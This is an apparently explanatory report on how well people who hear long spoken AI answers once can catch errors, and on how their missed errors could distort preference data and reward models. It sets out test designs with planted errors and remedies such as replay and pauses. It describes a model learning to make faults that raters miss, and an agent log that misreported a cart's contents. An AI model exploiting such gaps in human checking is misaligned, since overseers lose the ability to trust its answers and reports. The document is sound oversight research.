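Taste, boredom and a pleasant voice can change a rating even when the listener forgets nothing. But checking for errors depends on remembering details, and there is a simple argument that people who listen to long answers will do it badly.

1. Some errors show only when someone compares details that are far apart, or details whose exact wording matters.
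2. A person who hears the answer once often no longer has those details in mind when she needs them.
3. Nothing else in the setting supplies them.
4. So she lets such errors pass.
5. Approvals and preference data then treat faulty answers as good, and a model trained on that data can learn to make the faults that listeners miss.

The tablet answer, with its limit of three a day and its schedule of one every six hours, fits the argument so well only because it is a made-up example. Real answers may contain few errors like it, and listeners can use more than their memory to check them.

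### How many errors need a comparison

Most mistakes in AI answers are probably plain false statements. Someone who knows how many bones the human body has can catch a wrong number as soon as she hears it. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, planted both false statements and contradictions in their test answers because language models regularly made both. One answer told people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that the wolf would not notice them. A listener needs no memory to catch that contradiction, since its two halves come one after the other.

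The longer an answer is, the more chances there are for claims far apart in it to contradict each other. An answer with n claims contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, so 5 claims make 10 pairs and 30 claims make 435. Most of those pairs consist of unrelated claims, which is why a long list of independent tips is still easy to check. A comparison of three insurance policies may be shorter but contain far more pairs of related claims.

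Some errors can be caught only by comparing the answer with the original request. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which describes a set of tests for AI customer-service agents, reports that voice agents sometimes complete one part of a request and leave the rest undone. A caller has a better chance of catching this kind of error because she knows what she asked for.

Nobody has good figures on how often a long spoken answer contradicts itself. The argument only needs it to happen sometimes, and it does.

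### Whether the details are really gone

Sachs's listeners still noticed changes of meaning after about 40 seconds. A rater who knew beforehand that the doses mattered could probably remember "three a day" for three minutes by repeating it to herself.

A listener usually doesn't know beforehand which claims will matter, and if an answer makes 30 of them, she can't rehearse them all. In one study, schoolboys who heard an explanation of booms and recessions twice still did much worse than those who read it on questions that combined several parts of the explanation. So it is reasonable to think that listeners often forget exact details that nothing has marked as important. They are much less likely to forget the gist, or a figure they were waiting for.

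This evidence comes from passages, not AI answers. In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2024) report two experiments on information from smart speakers. They measured recall in the first, which could have helped to fill this gap, but left the results out of the article.

In Anderl and colleagues' first experiment, listeners reported about as much mental effort as people who read an encyclopedia page (86.9 and 85.9 out of 100, not a reliable difference). The listeners rated the information slightly less understandable, at 5.61 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.97 for the readers.

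Practice may make a large difference. In a review of research on voice search, Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024) note that sighted people find voice-only information harder to understand than people with visual impairments do. Ji and colleagues also found very little research on biases in voice-only search.

### What else could supply the details

In many settings a rater doesn't have to rely on memory. She may be able to replay the answer or read a transcript, and the later sections on remedies cover how well these work. She can also ask the assistant to repeat a figure or look it up herself, and she may already know it. Memory is her only source for the details when she lacks expertise and hears the answer only once, but in few other cases.

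People may not use the help available to them, though. In the first experiment by Anderl and colleagues, 44 of 600 people (7%) admitted looking up the facts online. The researchers removed them from the analysis, and found that people who heard the answers were about as likely to look things up as people who read them. Paid participants have little reason to check general knowledge, and someone deciding how much medicine to take may be more careful. But *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on reliance on conversational agents, describes a study of medical questions in which people with access to an AI system checked facts significantly less, and did worse.

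A listener who misses a number can recover it by asking the assistant again, but the reply is weak evidence that the number is right, because the assistant may repeat its own mistake.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways for an AI assistant to help raters check facts. Showing raters only the evidence the assistant had found, alongside search results, raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on items the assistant had judged correctly, and did not lower it on items the assistant had judged wrongly. No other form of help did both. The same help would be hard to offer by voice, because reading the evidence aloud gives the listener even more to remember.

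Spoken answers often don't name their sources. Gaiser and Utz attributed some of their answers to a reputable source, some to a less reputable one and some to none. Listeners found answers with no source about as credible as those from a reputable source, with scores of 5.79 and 5.80 out of 7 in the first experiment and 5.91 and 5.81 in the second. Readers rated unsourced answers less credible in the first experiment but not in the second, so it isn't clear that listeners are worse than readers at discounting them. Still, a listener who doesn't notice that a source is missing is unlikely to look for one.

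### Planted errors, heard and read

The best evidence on whether listeners miss errors comes from these two research projects. In both, some people heard false information and others read the same information, then judged how credible it was.

Gaiser and Utz tested 399 people in Germany and then another 398. Each person got six answers from an invented product called Yoursearch, either as a search result on a screen or in the voice of Amazon's Alexa. Three answers were accurate and three contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf. People rated from 1 to 7 how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was.

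| | Accurate answers | False answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, read | 5.79 | 5.16 | 0.63 |
| Experiment 1, heard | 5.79 | 5.48 | 0.31 |
| Experiment 2, read | 5.84 | 5.24 | 0.60 |
| Experiment 2, heard | 5.94 | 5.56 | 0.38 |

False content lowered the ratings in every case, but less when people heard the answers than when they read them. The size of each drop is hard to interpret because the accurate and false answers were about different questions. The comparison between listeners and readers is more reliable because both groups got the same answers.

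The table raises more concern about people in general than about listeners in particular, because even readers rated false answers above 5 out of 7. If everyone who noticed a false answer lowered their rating by three points and nobody else changed theirs, the drops in the first experiment would mean that about 21% of readers and 10% of listeners noticed. The real shares could be quite different, but these estimates suggest that both groups believed most of what they were told.

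Anderl and colleagues presented the same short answers in three forms, as a static encyclopedia page, a video of a chatbot typing out its reply, and a video of a smart speaker talking. Half of the answers contained two to four errors. After exclusions, the first experiment had 556 people and the second had 666. The table shows how well people told accurate answers from faulty ones.

| Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
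|---|---|---|
| Voice and static page | Voice worse | Voice worse |
| Voice and typed-out chat | Voice worse | No reliable difference |
| Typed-out chat and static page | No reliable difference | Chat worse |

In the second experiment, readers of the typed-out chat did not do as well as readers of the encyclopedia page, which suggests that being unable to look back was not the only reason listeners did worse. Anderl and colleagues think listeners did worse both because speech is harder to check than text and because anything that resembles a conversation makes people less critical. Utz says people are less critical because in conversation we assume that what others tell us is true and don't ask for sources.

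*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) also suggests that a voice can affect people's judgment of an answer other than by straining their memory. In an experiment with 2,165 people, those who got a simulated chatbot's replies as both speech and text rated the information as more accurate than those who got only text. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups had the replies in writing.

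People may not know that hearing information can make it seem more credible to them. Anderl and colleagues' participants rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy when asked about sources in general, but they found the same information more credible when it came from a talking speaker than from an encyclopedia page.

These experiments support the claim that people miss more errors when they listen, but they don't show that memory is the reason. They also provide little evidence about long answers, because the answers in both projects were short. No one seems to have placed contradictory statements far apart in a spoken answer of several minutes and counted how many listeners reported the contradiction. The wrestling story, in which the champion is crowned three months too early, is only a hint of what such a test might find.

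Credibility ratings are also an imprecise measure of error detection. A listener can notice a wrong sentence and still find the answer believable overall, or give a low rating because she dislikes Alexa. To measure how well people check answers, researchers would need the detection rate (the share of errors that people report) and the false alarm rate (the share of correct answers they wrongly report as faulty).

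### Readers miss errors too

Readers check AI output badly, and if they do no better than listeners, an argument about listeners loses much of its force. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 77 people do three realistic tasks with a written assistant whose answers included plausible false information. The people who relied on it too much tended to copy and paste often and to skip reading the task carefully at the start. Some hesitated over the false information and then accepted it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that people judging AI-written plans and drafts were generally less accurate when these contained planted errors than when they were sound.

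An agent's trace, the record of the steps an AI system took to complete a task, may be the closest written counterpart to a long, complicated spoken answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check traces, with 12 participants in each.

In the first, people supervised an agent that used a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family of two adults and two small children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. The participants and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts, although the participants could check the record and screenshots. In another task, ordering a pizza, one participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

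The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary of the task specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had approached the task reasonably.

The researchers built a new interface for the third study that stated what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it (g = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old interface (g = 0.85). If confidence follows a bell curve, the average person in the first group was more confident than about 80% of the second. The study had only 12 participants, so these figures are imprecise, and it could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy.

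So text lets a rater check an answer without relying on memory, but it doesn't correct carelessness, misplaced trust or ignorance. The participant with the pizza could have looked at the cart, and a reader of the tablet answer can look back and compare the two doses. A listener who has forgotten the first dose can't find the conflict, however hard she tries.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They also argue that an overseer has to keep track of the agent's plan, earlier actions and current state, which loads working memory more than current interfaces allow for. Their position paper is about agents in general, and most of its cases involve text. Voice could plausibly make the problem worse, since saying "yes" takes little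 effort and the listener can't look back at the question after answering it.

### From missed errors to training

Listeners' mistakes can damage training when nearly all of them miss the same fault, because those mistakes don't cancel out over thousands of votes. Mistakes that vary from listener to listener might do little damage, since many of them cancel out.

Suppose listeners compare a correct answer with a faulty one that sounds smoother. A share p of them notice the fault and vote for the correct answer. The others judge by sound, and 60% of them vote for the faulty one. Its share of the votes is

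w = 0.6 × (1 − p)

The faulty answer gets 30% of the votes if half the listeners notice the fault, but 54% if only a tenth do. In this example, the correct answer wins if more than one listener in six notices the fault.

The reward model described earlier would learn the same thing. With enough votes on a pair, it fits them best when the faulty answer's number exceeds the correct answer's by ln(w / (1 − w)). If the faulty answer wins 54% of the votes, the difference is +0.16, which pushes training slightly toward the fault. If it wins 30%, the difference is −0.85, which pushes training clearly away from it. Listeners don't have to be good checkers for training to go in the right direction, but they do need to catch some of the errors. The main risk is from faults that almost nobody catches by ear, particularly if the faulty answers are also more pleasant to hear.

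Some evidence suggests that people's preferences after spoken conversations follow correctness only loosely. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists 25 models with two scores from live calls. An Elo rating reflects which calls people preferred, and a completion score gives the share of calls in which the model completed the task. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.47, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.

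The model with the highest Elo rating, a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, scored 1078 and completed 74.1% of its tasks. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus scored 844 but completed 87.4%. On the usual Elo scale, callers would prefer the Gemini model to the Qwen model about 79% of the time, even though it completed fewer tasks.

Callers may know that a booking failed and still prefer the call with the quicker or friendlier voice, so memory may have little to do with their preference. A developer who trains on these preferences gets a similar result whether or not memory is the cause.

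Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. For spoken answers, this remains a prediction. To test it, someone would have to train one model on judgments made by ear and another on judgments made from text, then compare how often each makes errors that depend on details far apart in the answer. The loop is the last and weakest step of the argument. The mechanism is sound, but nobody has shown that it happens on a scale that matters.

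### How much there is left to check

The harm from missed errors also depends on how many errors the answers contain. Until recently, voice models made far more mistakes than text models. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) put 2,931 questions to 12 voice systems and several text models. Across five kinds of question, the best text models averaged 54.0% correct and the best voice systems 11.3%. In competition mathematics, GPT-5 got 74.8% in text, while OpenAI's voice model got 6.1%. The gap was smaller for simple facts, with scores of 48.3% for text and 27.4% for voice.

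Lin and colleagues suggested that a text model can draft and revise an answer before giving it, while a voice model has to start talking almost at once and can't revise what it has already said. Listeners face a similar limit, since they have to follow the answer as it is spoken and can't easily go back over it.

Those figures are now out of date. *τ-Voice* (2026) tested voice agents on customer-service tasks, such as changing an order, with simulated callers. When Sierra released the test, text agents that could reason before replying completed about 85% of the tasks, while voice agents completed 31–51% with clear audio and 26–38% with realistic noise and interruptions. By December 2026, the best voice model on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Phonic 1.1, scored 82.8% on a newer version of the test, and Gemini 4 Live scored 75.0%. OpenAI's voice model from August 2025 scored 30.4% on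 the same version. The leaderboard has no scores for text models, so the remaining gap between text and voice is uncertain, but it must be far smaller than it was. Nine models now score above 98% on a separate test of reasoning questions asked aloud.

One reason for the improvement is that some voice models can now pass harder reasoning to other models they are paired with. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (September 2026) describes one such model. Smaller models still struggle with hard questions. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), the gap between speech and text for one small open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, grew from 3.1% on ordinary tests to 19.7% on tests that required more reasoning.

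Better models reduce the harm from careless listening more than one might expect. The table shows what share of the results a rater approves would be faulty with two models. One succeeds about 30% of the time, like OpenAI's in August 2025, and the other about 83% of the time, like Phonic 1.1. The first row is for a rater who catches half of all failures and wrongly rejects a tenth of the good results. The second is for a rater who catches 80% of failures.

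| | Model succeeds 30% of the time | Model succeeds 83% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rater catches 50% of failures | 56% of approved results faulty | 10% |
| Rater catches 80% of failures | 34% | 4% |

With these assumptions, replacing the model helps much more than replacing the rater. But a model that reasons better can also give more complicated answers, and its remaining errors may be subtler. People also get worse at spotting failures when failures are rare. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who seldom need to step in lose the ability to engage with the system effectively. A rater who caught half of a bad model's failures might therefore catch a smaller share of a good model's.

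### Verdicts by task

The evidence supports a different conclusion for each of the three judging tasks described earlier. In the table, "short" means up to about a minute and "long" means several minutes. No experiment has found an exact point at which listeners begin to fail, so the conclusions are judgments based on studies of passages and short answers, and they apply to someone who hears the answer once.

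| Task | Short answer | Long answer with mostly independent points | Long answer whose details depend on each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | Dependable | Dependable | Dependable as a record of how it sounded, but a poor guide to whether it is right |
| Checking a claim | Good if she knows the subject | Good for facts she knows, poor for figures she must look up afterwards | The same, with a greater risk of mixing up similar figures |
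| Checking whether parts agree | Possible, though many people miss even nearby contradictions | Little to check | Not dependable |

After a long answer, listeners retain their overall impression best, but they tend to treat it as a measure of accuracy. Developers can ask listeners whether they enjoyed a four-minute explanation, but shouldn't take their approval as a sign that it is correct.

A listener's ability to check a single claim depends more on what she knows than on how long the answer is. If she has to look up a figure, she should write it down or stop the answer when she hears it.

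Consistency between the parts of a long answer is the one thing developers shouldn't ask people to judge from a single hearing. This advice is based on how well people understand and remember passages, and on repeated findings that listeners are slightly worse than readers at catching planted errors. A direct test on long answers would make the case stronger, but people who miss contradictions in short answers are unlikely to do better when the conflicting statements are three minutes apart.

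A few details are easier to check when they are read out just before the listener says "yes". Air traffic control uses a similar routine, in which a pilot repeats an instruction and the controller listens for any difference from what she said. A user who hears "Tuesday the ninth at half past two" can likewise compare a few details with what she asked for. She can't check an answer this way if it tells her something new. A patient asking about tablets, for example, doesn't already know the correct answer.

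A user can't approve a long proposal this way. If an assistant describes a trip with three flights, two hotels and different cancellation terms, and then asks "Shall I book it?", she has to check from memory whether all the parts fit together. She would do better to approve one booking at a time. Even then, her "yes" covers only what she heard. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that carrying out an action is not evidence that it had the intended result. An assistant can read back the right date and still book the wrong one, and the user can't detect that error by listening carefully.

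## How to tell whether memory is shaping the ratings

To find out whether raters remembered enough of the spoken answers to judge them, a developer has to plant errors in some answers and see which ones the raters miss. Checking whether the raters paid attention and how far they agreed doesn't show how much they remembered.

### Attention, confidence and agreement

Broukhim and colleagues used a nonsense answer as an attention check. Seven of 53 listeners and five of 53 readers failed it, a difference small enough to be chance. Such a check removes people who aren't listening at all. But a listener needs only the gist to recognise nonsense, so she can pass and still forget the daily limit in the tablet answer.

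Even people who read answers can pass an attention check and still miss many errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, included some written answers to a different question. Crowdworkers rated these below the genuine answers more than 97% of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers examined 300 examples for each type of error themselves and found that crowdworkers had underreported factual errors and misreadings of the request, especially when the answer sounded assertive. The crowdworkers had the text in front of them, so forgetting can't be the main reason they missed these errors.

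Asking raters how sure they are doesn't help much either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident.

Agreement between raters is more tempting as a sign of quality. Researchers often report it as an intraclass correlation (ICC), which gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences between raters and from chance. If one rater's scores have a reliability of r, the average of k raters' scores has a reliability of

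k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For Broukhim and colleagues' listeners, r was .312 and each answer had 9.2 raters on average:

(9.2 × .312) / (1 + 8.2 × .312) = 2.87 / 3.56 = .81

A reliability of .81 is good by the usual standards. It means that another panel of similar listeners would probably give the answers similar average scores, but those scores could still be wrong. If nobody remembers the limit of three tablets a day, all nine raters may score the tablet answer highly, and their shared mistake counts in the formula as a real quality of the answer. Twenty such raters would have a higher reliability, .90, even if they all made the same mistake.

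Raters can agree more when they all forget the same detail. If four of the nine raters noticed the conflict between the doses, their low scores would differ from the other five raters' scores, and reliability would fall.

### Why more raters may not help

Suppose several raters independently look for an error in the same answer, and the developer accepts the majority's verdict. The chances in this table are calculated from hypothetical detection rates.

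| Chance that one rater detects the error | Majority of 9 detects it | Majority of 25 detects it |
|---|---|---|
| .8 | 98% | More than 99.9% |
| .3 | 10% | 2% |

A majority vote works very well for errors that most people notice, but when most people miss an error, the few who correctly report it are outvoted, and a larger panel makes this more likely.

The developer could instead investigate whenever anyone reports an error. If nine raters each had a 30% chance of detecting an error, at least one would report it 96% of the time. But if each rater also objected to 10% of correct answers, at least one would object to 61% of them, and somebody would have to check all those reports.

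This approach also relies on the raters missing different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how many pooling the reports would add. AI reviewers don't forget as listeners do, but listeners may also all miss the same details, such as a condition mentioned once in the middle of a long answer.

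### A test with planted errors

Researchers have tried most parts of the following test separately.

1. The developer writes answers lasting several minutes and has experts check them for errors.
2. She makes faulty copies of each answer. Some contain a false statement near the beginning, in the middle or near the end. Others contain two statements that contradict each other, either in neighbouring sentences or minutes apart.
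3. She assigns raters at random to one of four conditions: single-pass audio, audio with replay, audio with a transcript, or text alone. Each rater gets only one version of any answer, and many of the answers are error-free.
4. Raters score each answer as they normally would. Only then do they say whether it contained an error, and where.
5. After some answers, raters also answer a question about a detail, such as "What was the daily limit?"

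The developer should put the same error at different points in the same answer. If the early error is a wrong dose and the late one is a wrong date, listeners may catch one more often than the other for reasons unrelated to position. For contradictions, she can keep the later statement where it is and move only the earlier one.

In *Minding the load or loading the mind*, De Bruïne, Jolles and van den Broek (2021) used this method with 161 adults, who read six-sentence stories one sentence at a time. One story ended with two girls enjoying cookies in the garden. An earlier sentence said either that one of them lived on the sixth floor and had no garden or, in the matched version, that her house had a big garden. The final sentence was the same in both versions, so any extra reading time came from the contradiction. People spent 809 milliseconds longer on it when the conflicting sentence came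 immediately before, but only 357 milliseconds longer when three other sentences came between. So the distance between conflicting sentences can matter even in a story of about 60 words.

Other participants had to remember six letters while they read. They slowed down less at contradictions between neighbouring sentences than people with nothing extra to remember, so a rater with a full working memory may miss a nearby contradiction as well as a distant one. Interruption alone doesn't explain the difference between the groups. A third group judged whether each letter rhymed with a Dutch word but didn't have to remember it, and they still slowed down more at the contradictions than the group remembering letters.

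The error-free answers need careful checking, because real documents contain more mistakes than their authors think. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* tested an AI model on 50 research papers and judged 136 of the 196 inconsistencies it suggested to be genuine and missed by the papers' authors. If a supposedly sound answer contains a real error, the most careful raters will appear to raise false alarms.

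Asking raters where the error was prevents them from getting credit for lucky guesses. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025), 48 people read short sentences aloud and then heard the computer's transcription once. They correctly judged whether it contained a mistake 76% to 85% of the time, depending on how the computer presented it, but located only 49% of the mistakes.

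The question about a detail is needed because people can miss a contradiction even when they remember both statements. In *Text validation* (Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit, 2023), readers judged whether sentences fitted what they had read, and they overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. When another experiment turned the same sentences into direct questions, people answered about as accurately as they did for consistent sentences. They apparently knew the facts but hadn't used them to judge the sentences. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, by contrast, people who missed a contradiction often recalled only one of the two statements or neither, though some remembered both and explained the conflict away.

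The developer should ask about details only occasionally, and vary which ones. Otherwise raters will start memorising numbers, and the test will no longer show how they normally listen.

Comparing the average scores of the copies with and without the error in each condition shows whether the error affects the ratings. If readers take off 20 points for a contradiction and listeners take off 5, listening has removed most of the contradiction's effect on the score. The error reports and memory questions can then help explain why.

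### Detection, false alarms and d′

A rater's detection rate means little without her false alarm rate, since someone who objects to every answer has a perfect detection rate.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to combine the two rates into a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). It shows how well a person can tell faulty answers from sound ones, separately from how willing she is to report a fault:

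d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of .50 becomes 0, .80 becomes 0.84 and .10 becomes −1.28. If readers report 80% of errors and object to 10% of correct answers, their d′ is

0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

A d′ of 0 means that a person can't tell faulty answers from correct ones. The next table compares these invented readers with two invented groups of listeners that each report half of the errors.

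| Group | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
| Listeners who notice less | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |
| Listeners who are more cautious | 50% | 2% | 2.05 |

The cautious listeners can tell good answers from bad almost as well as the readers, but they object only when they are very sure. Forgetting could explain the results of the listeners who notice less, while the cautious ones mainly need encouragement to object.

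Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to reject items rather than worse at spotting faults. Flores Cruz (2026), in *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, tested readers' ability to find inconsistencies in text presented at different speeds. People caught more at 100 words a minute than at 600, but they were also more willing to report an inconsistency, and speed made no reliable difference to how well they could tell faulty passages from sound ones. The detection rate alone would have suggested that slower text made people better at finding errors.

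*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) gives an example of a realistic d′. Twelve people with teaching experience saw an AI system's scores for teaching videos, and some of the scores were deliberately wrong. Participants disagreed with 44% of the wrong scores and 10% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of 1.13.

A rater who judges only a few answers may raise no false alarms, which makes z infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of detections and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of faulty answers and to the number of sound ones, before calculating the rates.

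### Telling memory from other causes

| Cause | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Memory | Distance between contradictory statements hurts single-pass listeners more than readers. Replay and transcripts help. Listeners who miss the conflict often can't recall the earlier detail. |
| Inattention | Raters miss even obvious errors wherever they come, and give most answers similar scores. |
| Poor sound | Listeners mishear the crucial words even when they hear that sentence on its own. |
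| Lack of knowledge | Raters miss false facts in text as well as audio, but catch contradictions that need no outside knowledge. |
| Different standard | Listeners report the error when asked but hardly lower the score, or have the same d′ as readers with fewer reports of both kinds. |

The best evidence that memory is shaping the ratings is that putting contradictory statements farther apart reduces detection more for people who hear an answer once than for people who read it. Suppose readers detect 70% of nearby contradictions and 65% of distant ones, while people who hear the answer once detect 60% and 25%. Detection falls by 5 percentage points for readers and 35 for listeners. Dislike of the voice or a general reluctance to complain is unlikely to explain the extra 30 points, because either should affect nearby contradictions too.

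The position of a single false statement is weaker evidence of whether memory is shaping the ratings. The serial position curve suggests that listeners will remember a late error best, but a listener who recognises an error immediately only has to remember that she found one. Her mind may also wander more as the answer goes on, which would make late errors harder to catch.

A transcript also helps listeners who misheard a word, so improvement with a transcript doesn't prove that memory was the problem. Nowrin and Vertanen's participants missed half of the mistakes in sentences of five to ten words, even though they had very little to remember. To check for mishearing, a developer can play the crucial sentence alone to other listeners and ask them to write down what they heard. She can also adjust for listeners' ratings of the sound quality. In Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, this adjustment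 hardly changed the effects of length and order. But neither check can completely separate the effects of poor sound from those of limited memory, because the effort of making out words leaves less capacity for remembering them.

Inattentive listeners can still pass a nonsense check. In the follow-up group where many of Broukhim and colleagues' listeners gave nearly every answer a similar score, the faster half didn't consistently rate any answers above others. Including such people in a comparison would make inattention look like forgetting.

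Dong and colleagues found a clear case of missing knowledge. The narrator of a biology video placed DNA copying in the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 teachers accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first rated it. One admitted to not knowing enough to judge, a problem that replaying the video would not have fixed.

It is easiest to tell that a listener is applying a different standard when she gives both a score and an error report. If she reports that the two doses conflict but still gives the tablet answer 85 out of 100, she remembered enough to notice the conflict and decided that it didn't matter much. A developer who disagrees with her should change the rating instructions, not the audio.

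### If the test finds no effect

If a small test finds that distance harms listeners no more than readers, the result would mean very little. Suppose people detect about half of the errors, and the developer has 200 independent judgments for each of the four combinations of distance (near or far) and format (single-pass audio or text). Her estimate of the extra harm distance does to listeners would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 800 judgments per combination, the margin would be about 7 points. The real margins would be wider because judgments from the same rater are not fully independent.

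She should therefore decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then check whether the results rule out one that large, which statisticians call an equivalence test. Broukhim and colleagues used such tests to compare how far apart listeners scored the two answers in a pair. They concluded that this gap was close for listeners who heard the earlier conversation in a single voice and those who read it on screen. They could not establish whether their most expressive voice was equivalent to the original.

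A test can also find no difference between listeners and readers because its errors were so obvious that everyone caught them, or so subtle that readers missed them too. Raters who are told about planted contradictions may rehearse every number they hear and so do better than they normally would. Mixing the faulty answers into normal rating work gives a more realistic result.

If a large, realistic test finds no effect, memory probably isn't distorting ratings of answers of that length and difficulty. Listeners could still rate answers differently from readers because of the voice, or because they want something different from an answer.

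## Replay, pauses and shorter answers

If a test with planted errors shows that forgetting distorts the ratings, a developer can still evaluate the answers as audio by letting raters replay them, changing their pace, or having the model say less. These remedies help with different memory limits, and some also remove things the rater needed to check.

### Hearing it again

Replay lets the listener hear the exact words she has forgotten. The time this takes depends on how much she already knows about the problem. In the tablet answer, the limit of three tablets a day comes near the start and the six-hour schedule comes near the end. The table shows four ways to go back to these instructions, assuming that each is in a sentence of about 15 words.

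| What the rater does | Extra time | What she has to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Hears the whole answer again | 4 minutes | Nothing |
| Replays the opening until she hears the limit | 24 seconds | That the answer gave a limit near the start |
| Jumps to both sentences in the recording | 12 seconds, plus the search | Which sentences matter and roughly where they are |
| Rereads both sentences in a transcript | 8 seconds, plus a glance to find them | Which sentences matter |

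A second full hearing is the slowest option, and the two instructions are still more than three minutes apart, so the rater again has to remember "three" while the assistant talks about other things. This is much easier if she already suspects a problem with the doses, because she can concentrate on that one figure. If she noticed nothing wrong the first time, she has no reason to concentrate on it and probably none to press replay.

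Language examiners have long disagreed about whether to play recordings once or twice, so most of the evidence on replay comes from tests of second-language comprehension. In *The Effects of Single and Double Play upon Listening Test Outcomes*, Field (2015) gave 73 students who had recently arrived at a British university a recorded lecture with ten questions. The students expected to hear it only once, but Field then played it again, and their average score rose from 3.73 to 4.75.

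Most students improved after the second hearing, but they left most of their mistakes uncorrected. After the first hearing, 458 of the 730 answers were wrong or blank, and the students corrected only about a fifth of these. They also changed about one in eleven of their correct answers to wrong ones. Field suggests that a wrong guess during the first hearing may shape how people understand the second. Similarly, a rater who has already decided that an answer is correct may interpret a replay to fit that judgment.

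Field also interviewed 36 other students, who had known they would hear a recording twice, and asked how they had used the second hearing. One of them corrected her answer to a question about an early film camera after noticing that only one person at a time could see the film. The same sentence in the recording gave the camera's weight as over 200 kilograms. She had no need to listen for that figure, and after two hearings she had gathered only that the camera was heavy. When the interviewer asked for the weight, she guessed a thousand.

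Field describes an earlier experiment by Sherman that gives more direct evidence that it helps to know what to listen for. Participants heard a recording twice. Some saw the questions before the first hearing, some between the two hearings, and some after the second. Participants said they would rather have the questions at the start, but those who saw them between the hearings scored highest, apparently because they could follow the whole passage first and then listen for particular facts.

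A developer could copy this arrangement by playing an answer once, asking raters whether the doses in it agree, and playing it again. Raters would probably find more conflicting doses, but they would be no better at finding faults the developer hadn't thought to ask about.

The 73 students whose scores Field compared didn't know they would get a second hearing, and people listen differently when they expect one. Holzknecht and Harding, in *Repeating the listening text*, tested 306 Austrian secondary school students on four English recordings of about three to four minutes. Each student heard two recordings once and two twice, and knew in advance which ones would be repeated. Hearing a recording twice improved scores on all four, but only by 0.11 to 0.36 standard deviations. It also made students slightly less anxious.

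However, students who expected a second hearing did worse after the first than students who expected only one. On multiple-choice questions, this was partly because they left nearly a third of the answers blank until the second hearing. But they also did worse on questions that needed a short written answer, where they left no more blanks than the other students. A replay button may therefore make raters listen less carefully the first time. This does little harm if they use the button, but Broukhim and colleagues' listeners seldom went back to the first answer after hearing the second.

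Replay also takes time that the developer could spend collecting more judgments. Jones's *Listen Once Or Twice* points out that playing everything twice makes a test nearly twice as long, so examiners can include fewer questions and the scores become less reliable. In Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, about nine listeners per answer gave a reliability of .81. If replay halved the number of listeners, reliability would fall to about .68, unless the second hearing made their scores more consistent. A developer might accept that loss if nearly all raters miss the same error on a first hearing, since adding more raters who hear the answer only once wouldn't help.

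Outside a rating task, the quickest way to recover a missing detail is to ask the assistant for it. A rater should replay the recording instead, because the assistant may compose a new reply with a different figure from the one she is judging.

### Pauses

Pauses help a listener who is still working out one sentence when the next begins. People generally learn better from multimedia lessons split into short segments than from continuous ones when they press a button to start the next segment. The gains are small to medium, and they also appear when the program sets the pauses. Segmented lessons take longer, and they improve memory more for people who already know something about the subject than for beginners.

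These lessons usually include pictures, so the results may not apply to speech alone. Singh and colleagues' five-second pauses, for example, didn't help their listeners. A pause gives people time to think about the last few sentences, but it doesn't remind them of something they heard three minutes earlier. Pauses also increase the time between related details. If an assistant divided the tablet answer into ten equal parts with five seconds between them, it would mention the two doses about 40 seconds farther apart.

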